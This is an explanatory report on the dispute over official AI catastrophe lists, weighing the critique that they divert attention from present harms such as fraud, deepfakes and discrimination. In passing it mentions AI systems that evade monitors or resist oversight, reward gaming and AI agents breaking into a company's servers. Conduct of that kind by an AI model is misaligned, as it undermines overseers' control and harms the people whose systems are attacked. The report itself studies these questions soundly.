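# The present-harms critique of official AI catastrophe rankings

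## What official AI risk lists contain and who disputes them

Governments, regulators and intergovernmental bodies publish documents that name the risks from artificial intelligence (AI) they consider most serious. This report calls these documents official risk lists, although most of them select risks without ranking them. Attacks with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks and AI systems that escape human control are prominent on the lists. Critics, most of them from the field of AI ethics, object that the lists draw attention away from present harms, meaning harms from AI that people have already documented. These are chiefly fraud, deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), discrimination and harm to workers. The dispute became public in the open letters of 2023. Researchers who study catastrophic risk answer that a government cannot wait for a catastrophe before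 it prepares. Catastrophic risk is the possibility of very large harm that is hard to reverse, such as mass deaths or the collapse of critical infrastructure.

A list can express priority through the order of its risks, through adjectives such as "urgent" or "pressing", or by leaving risks out. A government shows priority more tangibly when it gives some risks staff, money or legal duties and gives others none. These signals may conflict. A ministry can name discrimination in the opening lines of a strategy but employ nobody to measure it, in which case both its critics and its defenders can quote it accurately.

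### The Bletchley Declaration

On 1 and 2 November 2023, the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed on a text that the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The declaration has no numbered ranking of risks. One paragraph covers AI in everyday settings such as housing, employment, health and justice. The signatories list human rights, fairness, accountability, bias mitigation and privacy among the matters that need attention, also mention deceptive content, and call all of these issues "critically important". The next paragraph covers the "frontier" of AI, where they see "particular safety risks" from deliberate misuse and failures of control. They are "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and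 biotechnology, and they warn of "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

The text covers both agendas but gives more weight to frontier risk. The signatories say the everyday issues are urgent, but they describe work on frontier risks as "especially urgent", and the plan of work near the end is for frontier risk. The text does not mention fraud or job losses by name.

How much of today's AI the stronger language covers depends on what "frontier" means. The signatories meant highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, and some specialised systems with dangerous capabilities. General-purpose AI is the wider category of models and systems that can perform many kinds of task, such as the large language models behind chatbots, whereas a narrow system does a single job, such as matching faces. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) likewise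 defines the frontier by capability, with no fixed threshold of size or computing power, and notes that the boundary shifts with the tools and permissions people give a model.

That looseness drew early criticism. In July 2023 four AI companies defined frontier models as those that exceed the most advanced existing ones. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, called "frontier model" a "moving-target term" that exempts existing models from regulation, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. The governments' wording, "match or exceed", partly answers his objection because it covers the best models already on sale. It still leaves out older and cheaper systems that can clone a voice or reject a loan application.

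Official lists usually break misuse and loss of control down further. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or threats, and uplift is the ability that an AI system adds to what a person could do with other tools. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) uses the term CBRN uplift for cases where advanced AI significantly increases the capability of a state or anyone else to develop or use such weapons. Definitions of loss of control vary in strictness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment that grew out of the Bletchley summit, reserves the term for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear way of regaining it. The *Mapping* study also includes systems that resist or circumvent human oversight. A model that evades its monitors until engineers shut it down would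 fit only the looser definition.

The summit's organisers also excluded some harms, confining the agenda mainly to misuse and loss of control. In the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the event, officials wrote that they did not mean to minimise misinformation, bias and discrimination or mass automation. They thought these were better addressed through each country's own policies and existing international processes, including work at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the Council of Europe. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, also records that officials justified the narrow scope by pointing to these other forums. Whether this division of labour was fair depends on whether the other forums had comparable force. A broader scope was also available, since a discussion paper that the UK government published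 for the summit, with a note that it did not represent policy, had set social harms beside misuse and loss of control.

The summit programme did include some of those harms. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a set of summaries from the roundtable chairs, lists four sessions on risk in this order: misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability, loss of control, and the integration of frontier AI into society. The last session covered crime, election disruption and global inequality together. Its chair's summary describes the societal risks of known frontier AI as "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". The summary of the loss-of-control session is more guarded about existential risk, saying that current models posed none and that there was too little evidence to rule it out for future models. The order of sessions proves little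 by itself, but the UK government's statement as chair reported that participants found misuse, loss of control and capability leaps "particularly pressing".

Resources went to the same priorities. A minister told the UK Parliament that Britain had launched the world's first AI Safety Institute to test systems and do research. The institute has since changed its name and narrowed its remit. The minister also said that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would lead a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI. The declaration put no legal duty on anyone. Its signatories "encourage" developers to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities.

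### Two research communities

AI ethics is the research and advocacy community concerned with fairness, accountability, rights and power in AI systems that people already use. Its members include computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and social scientists. Two conferences founded in 2018 publish much of their work, AIES (on AI, ethics and society) and FAccT (on fairness, accountability and transparency). In a typical early study, also from 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how accurately commercial software classified the gender of faces across skin tones and published the gaps they found.

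Catastrophic-risk researchers, often called the AI safety community, study how advanced AI could cause very large harm and how to prevent it. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the field to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a superhuman AI could end human life. They also trace it to a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which turned such worries into engineering questions, including how to stop a system from gaming the reward its designers set and how people can supervise a system whose work they cannot fully check. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, has strongly influenced the field. Much of the field's newest work appears as preprints and blog posts from AI laboratories and independent researchers.

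The vocabularies of AI ethics and AI safety research barely overlap in places. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,775 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers. Racial disparity, facial recognition and a person's recourse against an automated decision came up only in the ethics papers, where work on labour conditions was also far more prominent. Catastrophic risk and hidden "backdoors" in models came up only in the safety papers.

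Ethics and safety researchers also have different standards of evidence. Ethics researchers rely on audits of deployed systems, studies of the institutions around them, and the participation of people those systems affect. Safety researchers rely on red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), tests of dangerous capabilities and, for systems not yet built, theory and forecasts. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, attributes this split to rival views of knowledge. In her account, safety research leans towards treating a model as a device whose inputs and outputs reveal what it is, while ethics research holds that a model's social setting shapes its behaviour. If a model gave expert-level laboratory instructions in a test, someone with the first view would already see a warning, while someone with the second would ask who would use the instructions, in what laboratory,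 and whether the test measured what its designers claim. Johnson also warns that researchers contest both labels and that the borders between the two fields are fluid.

More facts about the present might not settle the dispute. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into their premises. On existential risk and on jobs, opposing guests differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy agree on the current state of the technology and that human extinction would be bad, but disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. The result is at most suggestive for the dispute over official lists, because guests on one technology podcast are not a representative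 sample of the two communities.

To measure how separate the two communities are, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model score how far each paper engages with the other field, and 95.4% fell into a category they call disengagement. Only 32 papers confronted the other side outright, with ethics papers about four times as likely to do so. The scoring is rough. In a subset that the two researchers checked by hand, their scores and the model's agreed only modestly until they reviewed the disputed cases. Disengagement doesn't imply hostility either, since a paper on bias in hiring software has no particular reason to discuss bioweapons. Still, little of the quarrel takes place in research papers, and Johnson locates much of it on social media, at conferences and in the press.

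Roytburg and Miller studied 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. Yet 51% of authors with at least two papers had published work that touched both fields. The figures are compatible partly because the study sorted papers by keywords, and one term from the other field's list could be enough to count an author as working in both. Even on a stricter count, many researchers would not fit neatly into two closed camps, because both fields study how to explain a model's decisions, how to stop users from bypassing its safeguards and how to govern the companies that build it.

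### Two senses of "AI safety"

Part of the dispute is about what "AI safety" means. The UK government's introduction to the Bletchley summit defines it as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, including physical, psychological and economic harms to individuals as well as to nations. A few lines later, the same document limits the summit to misuse and loss of control. Readers who apply the broad definition will conclude that an "AI Safety Summit" skipped most of its subject, while those who take "AI safety" as the name of the catastrophic-risk field will find the agenda complete.

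*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) names these senses. Under the "Safety Conception", a research project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI, so work on bias, privacy and economic harm belongs as much as work on bioterrorism. Under the "Catastrophic Conception", the field deals only or mainly with catastrophic harms from future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that many safety researchers would accept the broad definition if asked, but often speak and organise themselves by the narrow one. For example, the AI Alignment Forum, a website where safety researchers discuss their work, cites the danger that powerful misaligned AI poses to civilisation as its reason for existing. The choice of definition helps to decide whose research gets funding and whom governments consult as experts.

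They favour the broad sense partly because it better explains what holds the field together. Most technical safety work consists of experiments on existing models and has no special link to catastrophe. A language model produces hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason, which is the text its developers trained it on, and a definition that puts these problems in separate fields hides the common cause. They also argue that a community should prevent more harm if it judges every project by how much harm it can be expected to prevent than if it sets aside present problems and the people who understand them. A narrow definition also lets companies talk about safety while they resist regulation of the products they sell now.

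Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the broad sense would not starve work on catastrophes of resources. Such work would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first wherever it prevented the most harm. This is a fair reply, but it assumes that funders and officials can estimate expected harm across very different cases. Much of the disagreement between the two communities is about how to weigh a small chance of mass death against fraud that happens every day. The broad sense also would not absorb all of AI ethics. Questions about who may legitimately hold power over others through AI, or what justice requires for people it has already wronged, are not about reducing harm, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini leave them outside AI safety on either definition.

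## The argument that catastrophe lists divert governments

The distraction argument is the claim that focusing on catastrophic or existential AI risk takes attention, money or legislation away from present harms. In this dispute, existential risk mostly means human extinction. The argument became prominent in 2023, when AI ethics researchers responded to two public appeals about advanced AI. Governments had not yet met at Bletchley, so the critics first targeted talk of extinction among scientists and company executives. That autumn, they made the same complaint about official priorities.

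### The open letters of 2023

The earlier appeal was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from a nonprofit that tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm. Its signatories, now more than 31,000, urged AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They asked whether society should risk "loss of control of our civilization", and whether it should let machines spread propaganda or automate away fulfilling jobs. Their proposals included independent audits, watermarks on synthetic media and liability for harm that AI causes.

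Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied to the pause letter on 31 March in a statement from DAIR (2023), the Distributed AI Research Institute that Gebru founded. The four had written a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, which the letter's organisers cited in support. They welcomed the idea of watermarks but objected that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, including the exploitation of workers, mass data theft, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They blamed this omission on longtermism, the view that the far-future effects of our actions should dominate decisions today. They wanted regulators to make companies disclose their training data and take responsibility for their products' output.

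The charge was too broad on synthetic media, since the four had just endorsed one of the letter's proposals on it. They had a better case on labour. The letter has a line about automation but does not mention the people who label training data or filter disturbing output. It does not mention discrimination either. Mitchell was blunter in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

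The Future of Life Institute replied the same day in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Its staff listed discrimination, misinformation, damage to labour and concentrated economic power as deeply concerning, described present and future harms as "not mutually exclusive challenges", and pointed to their support for the EU's AI Act. That October, the institute joined the youth group Encode Justice in another letter, which proposed three US policies to address current and future harms together.

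The other appeal of 2023, published on 30 May, was a single sentence saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, with more than 350 other researchers and executives. The statement did not mention deepfakes or hiring software, and it proposed no policy. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) responded the same day in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, where they argued from the history of technology that the people who control a tool are a greater danger than the tool.

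In the autumn, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) presented an open letter to the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, from more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners. The signatories included trade union federations, Amnesty International and the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies. They called the Bletchley summit a closed event, too concerned with remote existential risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". Their examples of harm were dismissal by algorithm, unfair profiling of loan applicants, biometric surveillance and predictive policing. "Existential" was a loose description of the summit's concerns, since one session was devoted to misuse, but the signatories were right that the organisers had left most of these harms to other forums.

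### The argument in four steps

The critics wrote open letters and essays, and none of them set out numbered premises. Their texts together support this version:

1. AI already causes real and serious harm.
2. The catastrophes that dominate official lists are speculative.
3. Attention, money and legislative time are limited, so priority for catastrophes takes some of them away from present harms.
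4. Governments should therefore reorder their lists and put present harms first.

*AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, a 2023 Scientific American article by Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, is a typical statement of the first premise. They named wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through software that manages workers. Hardly anyone in the dispute denies that these harms occur, and the Future of Life Institute explicitly acknowledges them. The useful evidence therefore concerns their size and cause, and comes from court records, reported losses, and audits of lending and hiring software. The premise would be weaker if AI turned out to add little to existing fraud and prejudice. Catastrophic-risk researchers face the same question when they measure how much AI adds to people's ability to make bioweapons.

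Some of the catastrophes in the second premise are more speculative than others. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (July 2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues called extinction by a rogue superintelligence extremely unlikely. They reasoned that, before eliminating people, such a machine would need an economy in which machines mine the metals, make the chips and run the power stations without human help. They argued that people could stop at each step towards such an economy.

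Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, doubt that the checkpoints would work. A superintelligence, if one existed, could get what it needed by persuading people or hacking their computers. Stopping development earlier would require governments and companies to recognise the danger and act together, and no frontier laboratory joined the pause proposed in 2023.

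That exchange is about extinction. On other dangers, Richards and colleagues are much closer to the official lists than their title suggests. They call mass death from the misuse of ordinary AI "a real possibility", and they think it would be alarming if governments built autonomous weapons with biological capabilities. They count cybersecurity among the present concerns that extinction talk might crowd out, whereas the Bletchley signatories list it as a frontier risk. Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group in Berlin, make a similar concession in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They attack the preoccupation with superintelligence but accept that companies are right to test their models for CBRN dangers. So the second premise is much weaker against a list headed by biological and cyber misuse than against the extinction statement.

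It can also go out of date. Relevant evidence includes trials of how much a model helps a novice in a laboratory and records of what AI agents do outside one. For example, METR, a group that tests AI systems, investigated the July 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Some critics have not changed their position. In January 2026, according to the UW Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026), Bender argued that current tools share little with the thinking, feeling machines of fiction. That may well be true, but software can break into a server without having feelings.

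Richards and colleagues make the fullest case for the third premise. They argue that governments can pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many dangers, and funders must choose what to support. They compare AI extinction with an asteroid strike, which has happened before and could end the species but gets little funding because climate change is more pressing. In their view, calling something a global priority necessarily takes attention and resources from something else.

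Governments obviously have finite resources, but the stronger claim that prioritizing bioweapons has prevented any of them from passing a law against deepfakes needs historical evidence. That evidence would include budgets, staff numbers and statutes from before and after governments began hearing about AI catastrophe, ideally with some way to judge what would have happened otherwise. Experiments can show whether reading about catastrophe makes people care less about present harms, but the results may not apply to parliaments.

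Scarcity forces a government to choose between present harms and catastrophic risks, but it is not a reason to prefer either. A catastrophic-risk researcher could use the same argument to complain that fraud takes staff away from pandemic prevention. Richards and colleagues try to justify putting present harms first by arguing that priority for existential risk may impair work on known risks, while "the converse is not true". They reason that work on present problems also blocks the routes to disaster. If people learn to resist AI scams, for example, they will be harder for a future machine to manipulate.

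Swoboda and colleagues examine a similar argument, which they call the Argument from Human Frailty. Its premises are that AI threatens humanity only through human recklessness, malice or bad judgement, and that there is already enough reason to curb these failings. Its conclusion is that takeover scenarios need little money of their own. They reply that someone may have to study the extreme scenarios to learn which failings matter most. The asymmetry also varies between harms. Training against fraud might help against a manipulative machine, but an audit of a bank's loan decisions would not show whether a chatbot can help someone grow a pathogen. To support the fourth step, critics would need to show that measures against present harms also lower the chance of catastrophe, or that they prevent more harm for the same money.

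Critics add three claims to this basic argument, and the same person often makes all three. The first is that talk of catastrophe displaces work on present harms, whatever anyone intends. The second is that companies promote such talk because it suits them. The third is about justice, and specifically about whose losses count as a catastrophe.

### Whether catastrophe talk displaces present harms

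The displacement claim does not require anyone to act in bad faith. Richards and colleagues think that most researchers who warn of extinction are sincere but have not considered the side effects of their warnings. BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) argues that audiences stop worrying about invented facts, lost creative work and breaches of privacy because these harms look trivial next to human annihilation.

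Swoboda and colleagues formalize and test this claim. In their reconstruction, the first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, leads companies to frame public discussion around future risks, and leads politicians to aim their bills at future AI. A second premise is that, if these effects occur, the talk distracts from real harms today. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether existential-risk talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

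Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear. They agree that executives are prominent, but so are rich and powerful people in many industries. Tobacco and energy companies used that position to play down risks, so it is odd to treat exaggeration as the typical corporate strategy. Swoboda and colleagues also found little sign that companies talk mainly about the future. For example, when Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate and biased pictures, its chief executive called the results unacceptable and took the feature offline.

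Swoboda and colleagues' evidence on politicians is the most relevant to official lists. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and related matters but vetoed one about catastrophic risk from the largest models, saying it overlooked smaller, specialised systems that could prove just as disruptive. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. Swoboda and colleagues also rely on a 2023 analysis by the researcher Erich Grunewald, who found that search interest in AI ethics and funding for ethics organisations had held steady or grown while concern about extinction rose. They conclude that the claim of distraction is "largely unsupported", though they accept that there may be some trade-offs. For instance, removing toxic material from training data might greatly reduce bias without reducing the risk of losing control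 of AI.

Swoboda and colleagues fairly conclude that the evidence they had doesn't prove displacement, but this doesn't show that none occurred. Even if funding for ethics groups grew, it might have grown more without the competition. Newsom's veto shows that one governor resisted catastrophe talk in one case, but it is weak evidence about the British government. Swoboda and colleagues concede that the UK summit, the case closest to the critics' complaint, emphasised existential risk. They excuse this as natural for an international meeting, much as a climate summit puts global warming before habitat loss. Someone who thinks discrimination by software is also an international problem won't accept that comparison. The political examples also end in 2024.

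The formal version leaves out whether the listed catastrophes are speculative and what governments should do, so it tests only the third premise in the outline above. Swoboda and colleagues say they aimed at a plausible line of thought rather than any critic's exact position.

Müller and Spielkamp, whose paper cites material from August 2025, respond to the point that resources need not be zero-sum. They agree that work on present accountability and work on long-term safety could in theory inform each other, but they think the problem is how longtermists calculate priorities. A longtermist multiplies the probability of an outcome by its value, and for extinction that value includes all the generations who would never live. Even a 1% chance of extinction then outweighs any harm confined to the present. A larger budget would not help under this rule, because the extra money would also go to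 preventing extinction.

The objection to the rule is strong, but a government can rank a biological attack highly without using the rule. Suppose, for illustration, that AI adds a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an attack that kills a million people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, which officials could compare with deaths from other causes without mentioning future generations. The weak point is the probability. If it were one in a hundred thousand, the expected toll would be ten deaths a year. Müller and Spielkamp object that figures for the arrival of human-level AI are personal judgements about something without precedent, and the same is true of figures for a first AI-assisted pandemic.

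### Whether the companies benefit

Hanna and Bender made the industry-interest charge directly, writing that corporate laboratories support their warnings with pseudoscientific reports that misdirect regulators towards imaginary scenarios, and that the voluntary commitments those companies gave the White House in 2023 were unenforceable. Their 2025 book, *The AI Con*, extends the charge, and in *Beyond the Hype* they describe the book as an exploration of whose interests the hype serves. The science journalist John Horgan, in *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School*, summarises the book's view that doom stories credit AI with extraordinary powers and cast its makers as the heroes who will save us from it. Bender said in January 2026 that when companies say AI, they mean "venture capitalists, please give us money".

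Müller and Spielkamp argue that a company takes no financial risk by warning about superintelligence. If the machine stays under control, the company keeps its profits, and if it escapes and kills everyone, profits no longer matter. Liability for a discriminatory product, by contrast, would cost the company money this year. Safety research also lets the company look responsible. As evidence, they cite job advertisements from Anthropic and OpenAI, where they saw many openings for work on speculative scenarios and fewer for work on effects on society. But one month's vacancies are weak evidence of how a company spends its money, and even weaker evidence of its motives.

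Joy Buolamwini, who tested face-classification software with Gebru, proposes a way to check whether companies that claim to fear their own tools are sincere. In an extract from her book *Unmasking AI* that AIPressRoom republished, she observes that these companies could decline to release the tools. This is a good test because withholding a tool requires a much greater sacrifice than signing a one-sentence statement.

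Some people who warn about AI have made greater sacrifices. Hinton gave up his post at Google in 2023 to speak freely. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that AI could end humanity, and NDTV reported that he left before his shares vested. A commentary in Fortune (2026) complained that Coxon appealed mainly to other AI researchers and gave people outside the laboratories no idea what to do. That is a reasonable complaint about the warning's usefulness, but it doesn't suggest that he was selling a product. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called that September for the industry to pace its development, and that Sam Altman agreed. By Buolamwini's standard, their words would count for little until their companies gave up revenue or accepted binding rules.

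Commercial interest can also favour the other side. Swoboda and colleagues recount that Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said existing problems with AI deserved full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. Meta was releasing its models for free download, and rules against dangerous models could have made that difficult. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, criticised the Bletchley summit's focus on doomsday. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the *Illusion* essay with Richards, is a vice president at Google. Fortune's *The A.I. safety debate isn’t just polarized* (2023) reports that the investor Marc Andreessen called the existential-risk position "non-scientific" and warned that regulation could create a cartel of government-approved vendors, shielded from start-ups and open-source rivals. Critics of Big Tech give a similar warning, but Andreessen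 also wanted everyone to build AI as fast as possible and rejected the concern with bias and hate speech.

What a company gains from catastrophe talk depends on its business. An established laboratory might welcome a licence that its smaller rivals can't afford, while an investor in those rivals would lose by it, so no general rule about the motives of "industry" fits both. Anyone who dismissed the extinction statement because Altman signed it would also have to dismiss the distraction argument because Clegg made it. Risto Uuk, the Swoboda study's second author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. That is a reason to check the study's choice of examples, but it does not make the conclusion false.

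A company's motives matter when officials have to rely on its word. If the only tests of how much a model helps with pathogens come from the company that built it, a regulator has good reason to want an independent repeat, whatever the results. The industry-interest charge is sensible here, but it justifies seeking better evidence about catastrophes rather than ranking them lower.

Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group, one of the organisers of the letter to Sunak, said that British public bodies were already using automated decisions in ways that exposed people to error and bias on a massive scale. Governments have their own interest in discussing rogue superintelligence instead, because a minister who does so does not have to account for the software in the benefits office. That interest proves nothing about the size of either danger, but it is a reason for someone outside government to check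 how the list was drawn up.

### Whose losses count as a catastrophe

Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, helped organise Google employees against a military contract before she left the company. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, an interview from May 2023, she responded to Hinton's statement on television that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. She paraphrased it as "Those aren't existential to me." She said the present harms fall hardest on Black people, women, disabled people and workers in precarious jobs, not on a wealthy man with investments in AI start-ups. Her argument would hold even if money were unlimited and every company sincere. She also asked why the public listened to Hinton after ignoring the women who had raised concerns earlier and with greater damage to their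 careers.

Buolamwini writes that AI systems "can kill us slowly" by denying people health care, housing and employment. She calls people harmed by such systems "excoded", such as a patient left without care by a hospital's triage software. On this view, the people who write risk lists make a moral choice before they estimate anything, because they count a thousand deaths in one day as a catastrophe but leave a thousand deaths from ten years of wrong decisions to the health ministry.

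Müller and Spielkamp add an argument from rights. A list that begins with extinction relies on a calculation in which a larger gain elsewhere can outweigh any loss, though the list looks neutral because almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad. Many people believe that rights cannot be outweighed in this way. If a government may not discriminate against an applicant to benefit others, it cannot excuse the discrimination by pointing to a pandemic it may have prevented. Müller and Spielkamp also describe a slower path to disaster, in which rights violations erode democracy until societies can no longer cooperate against any large threat. They admit that their claim that longtermists overlook such paths needs empirical research.

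The justice claim doesn't depend on whether catastrophes are speculative, and an audit of budgets couldn't refute it. It also doesn't always lead to the fourth step of the argument, since the signatories of the Bletchley letter asked chiefly for an "equal seat at the table" for the people whom AI harms most. Those people might still choose to keep bioweapons near the top of the rankings. The poor and the sick would probably fare worst in an engineered pandemic too, and Buolamwini writes that she doesn't oppose preventing AI systems that could kill on a large scale.

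## Evidence on fraud, deepfakes, discrimination and labour harm

Hardly anyone disputes that AI already causes harm, but official statistics seldom measure uplift, the additional harm caused by AI. They count cases in which AI played some role, including frauds that the same criminals would have committed without it, using a telephone and a script.

### Incident counts and their limits

The OECD keeps one of the widest tallies, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which tracks news coverage. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) puts the monitor's totals at about 2,700 records in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025 and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. Software collects the articles, sorts them and groups those that seem to concern the same event. The records include both incidents, in which AI caused harm, and hazards, in which it could have.

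These totals count media reports. They don't give a rate of harm, which would require dividing the number of harmful events by, for example, the number of people exposed or the number of times a system was used. If twice as many companies adopt chatbots and each chatbot fails as often as before, failures double although no chatbot is more dangerous. The count can also rise when newspapers take more interest in AI, or when the OECD changes how its software gathers articles. The World Internet Conference researchers warn in a footnote that growth in records is not growth in actual incidence, but they cite rapidly rising incident numbers when rating criminal misuse in their severity table.

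Some harms also get more news coverage than others. A deepfake video that falsely announced Catherine Connolly's withdrawal from Ireland's 2025 presidential election was bound to attract reporters. A job applicant rejected by software may never learn that software made the decision, in which case no reporter will hear of it. In 2025 the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, nearly five times the monitor's worldwide total for that year. The monitor is good evidence that AI causes many kinds of harm, but it can't show whether fraud is more common than discrimination. It will also miss losses spread thinly over many people, which some definitions of catastrophe exclude too.

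### Fraud

Most AI-assisted fraud is an old confidence trick made more convincing. Voice-cloning software can imitate a person from a short recording, so a criminal can phone a parent in their child's voice and ask for money urgently. Face-swapping software allows the same impersonation on video calls. Language models help earlier in the process by writing fluent messages and keeping up conversations with many targets. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), investment fraudsters use AI to generate thousands of conversations that each look different to the recipient, and add fake video endorsements from celebrities and chief executives. Organised gangs in Southeast Asia run many of the cryptocurrency investment scams using trafficked people as forced labour, and a model that can hold those conversations reduces the number of people a gang needs.

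Members of the public reported $893 million in losses from AI-related internet crime to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) for 2025, about 4% of the $20.877 billion reported for all internet crime. AI-related complaints made up about 2% of all complaints. People aged 60 and over lost $352 million of the AI-related total. This was the IC3's first count of such complaints, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), so there is no earlier year to compare it with. Reported losses from all internet crime rose 26% from 2024, but the figures can't show whether AI drove the rise.

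The table compares AI-related losses with all losses for five types of fraud. The shares and averages are calculated from the FBI totals.

| Type of fraud | AI-related losses | AI share of all losses of this type | Average loss, AI-related | Average loss, all complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $632 million | 7.3% | $145,000 | $119,000 |
| Business email compromise | $30 million | 1.0% | $224,000 | $123,000 |
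| Technical support | $19 million | 0.9% | $34,000 | $45,000 |
| Confidence and romance | $19 million | 2.0% | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| Employment | $13 million | 3.5% | $18,000 | $15,000 |

Across all crimes, AI-related complaints involved an average loss of about $40,000, almost twice the general average. Most of the difference comes from the mix of crimes rather than from AI making fraud more lucrative, because investment fraud causes large losses with or without AI. Victims of romance and technical-support fraud lost less on average when their complaints mentioned AI. The average loss was high for AI-related business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a manager or supplier and asks for a payment, but that figure comes from only 135 complaints.

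The label is also loose, because IC3 staff apply it to any complaint that refers to AI. A complaint about a fictitious "AI trading robot" would count even if the fraudster used no AI, while one from a victim who never suspected that a voice was synthetic would not. The FBI notes that investment fraud as a whole cost more than $8 billion and concludes that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. It may be right, but the gap between total and AI-labelled investment losses would also appear if most of those frauds used no AI. The figures don't match either. The breakdown by type of crime adds up to 13,496 complaints and about $799 million, well short of the headline totals, and two tables give different sums, $659 million and $742 million, for AI-related losses that involved cryptocurrency.

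Many victims never complain to the FBI. The Consumer Federation of America tried to correct for this and estimated losses of $148.2 billion from all online crime and $6.3 billion from AI-enabled fraud, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both estimates are about seven times the FBI's figures, so AI's share remains about 4%.

Impersonation by voice or video accounts for little of the recorded losses. The FBI attributes just over $5 million to "distress" calls in which a relative seems to be in trouble, the best-known scam using voice cloning. A single case can involve far more. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of his chief financial officer and colleagues. He had suspected the first message was fraudulent, but the call reassured him.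 This is about as close as a fraud case comes to proof of uplift, because the older method was failing before the deepfake call.

Security officials also worry about cloned voices for reasons other than financial fraud. Since April 2025 the FBI has recorded campaigns in which attackers imitate senior US officials to gain access to accounts and sensitive information. A government can fit such impersonation into a security agenda far more easily than a biased loan decision.

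### Deepfakes

Financial losses are a poor measure of the harm from sexual deepfakes, which mainly hurt the person pictured. Extortion was the second most common crime among the AI-related complaints that the FBI classified, yet the 1,764 cases had recorded losses of less than $3 million. "Nudifying" software takes an ordinary photograph and generates a naked body to match the face. Skilled people could make such fakes with photo-editing software decades ago, but the AI version needs no skill and takes seconds, so a schoolchild can make one of a classmate.

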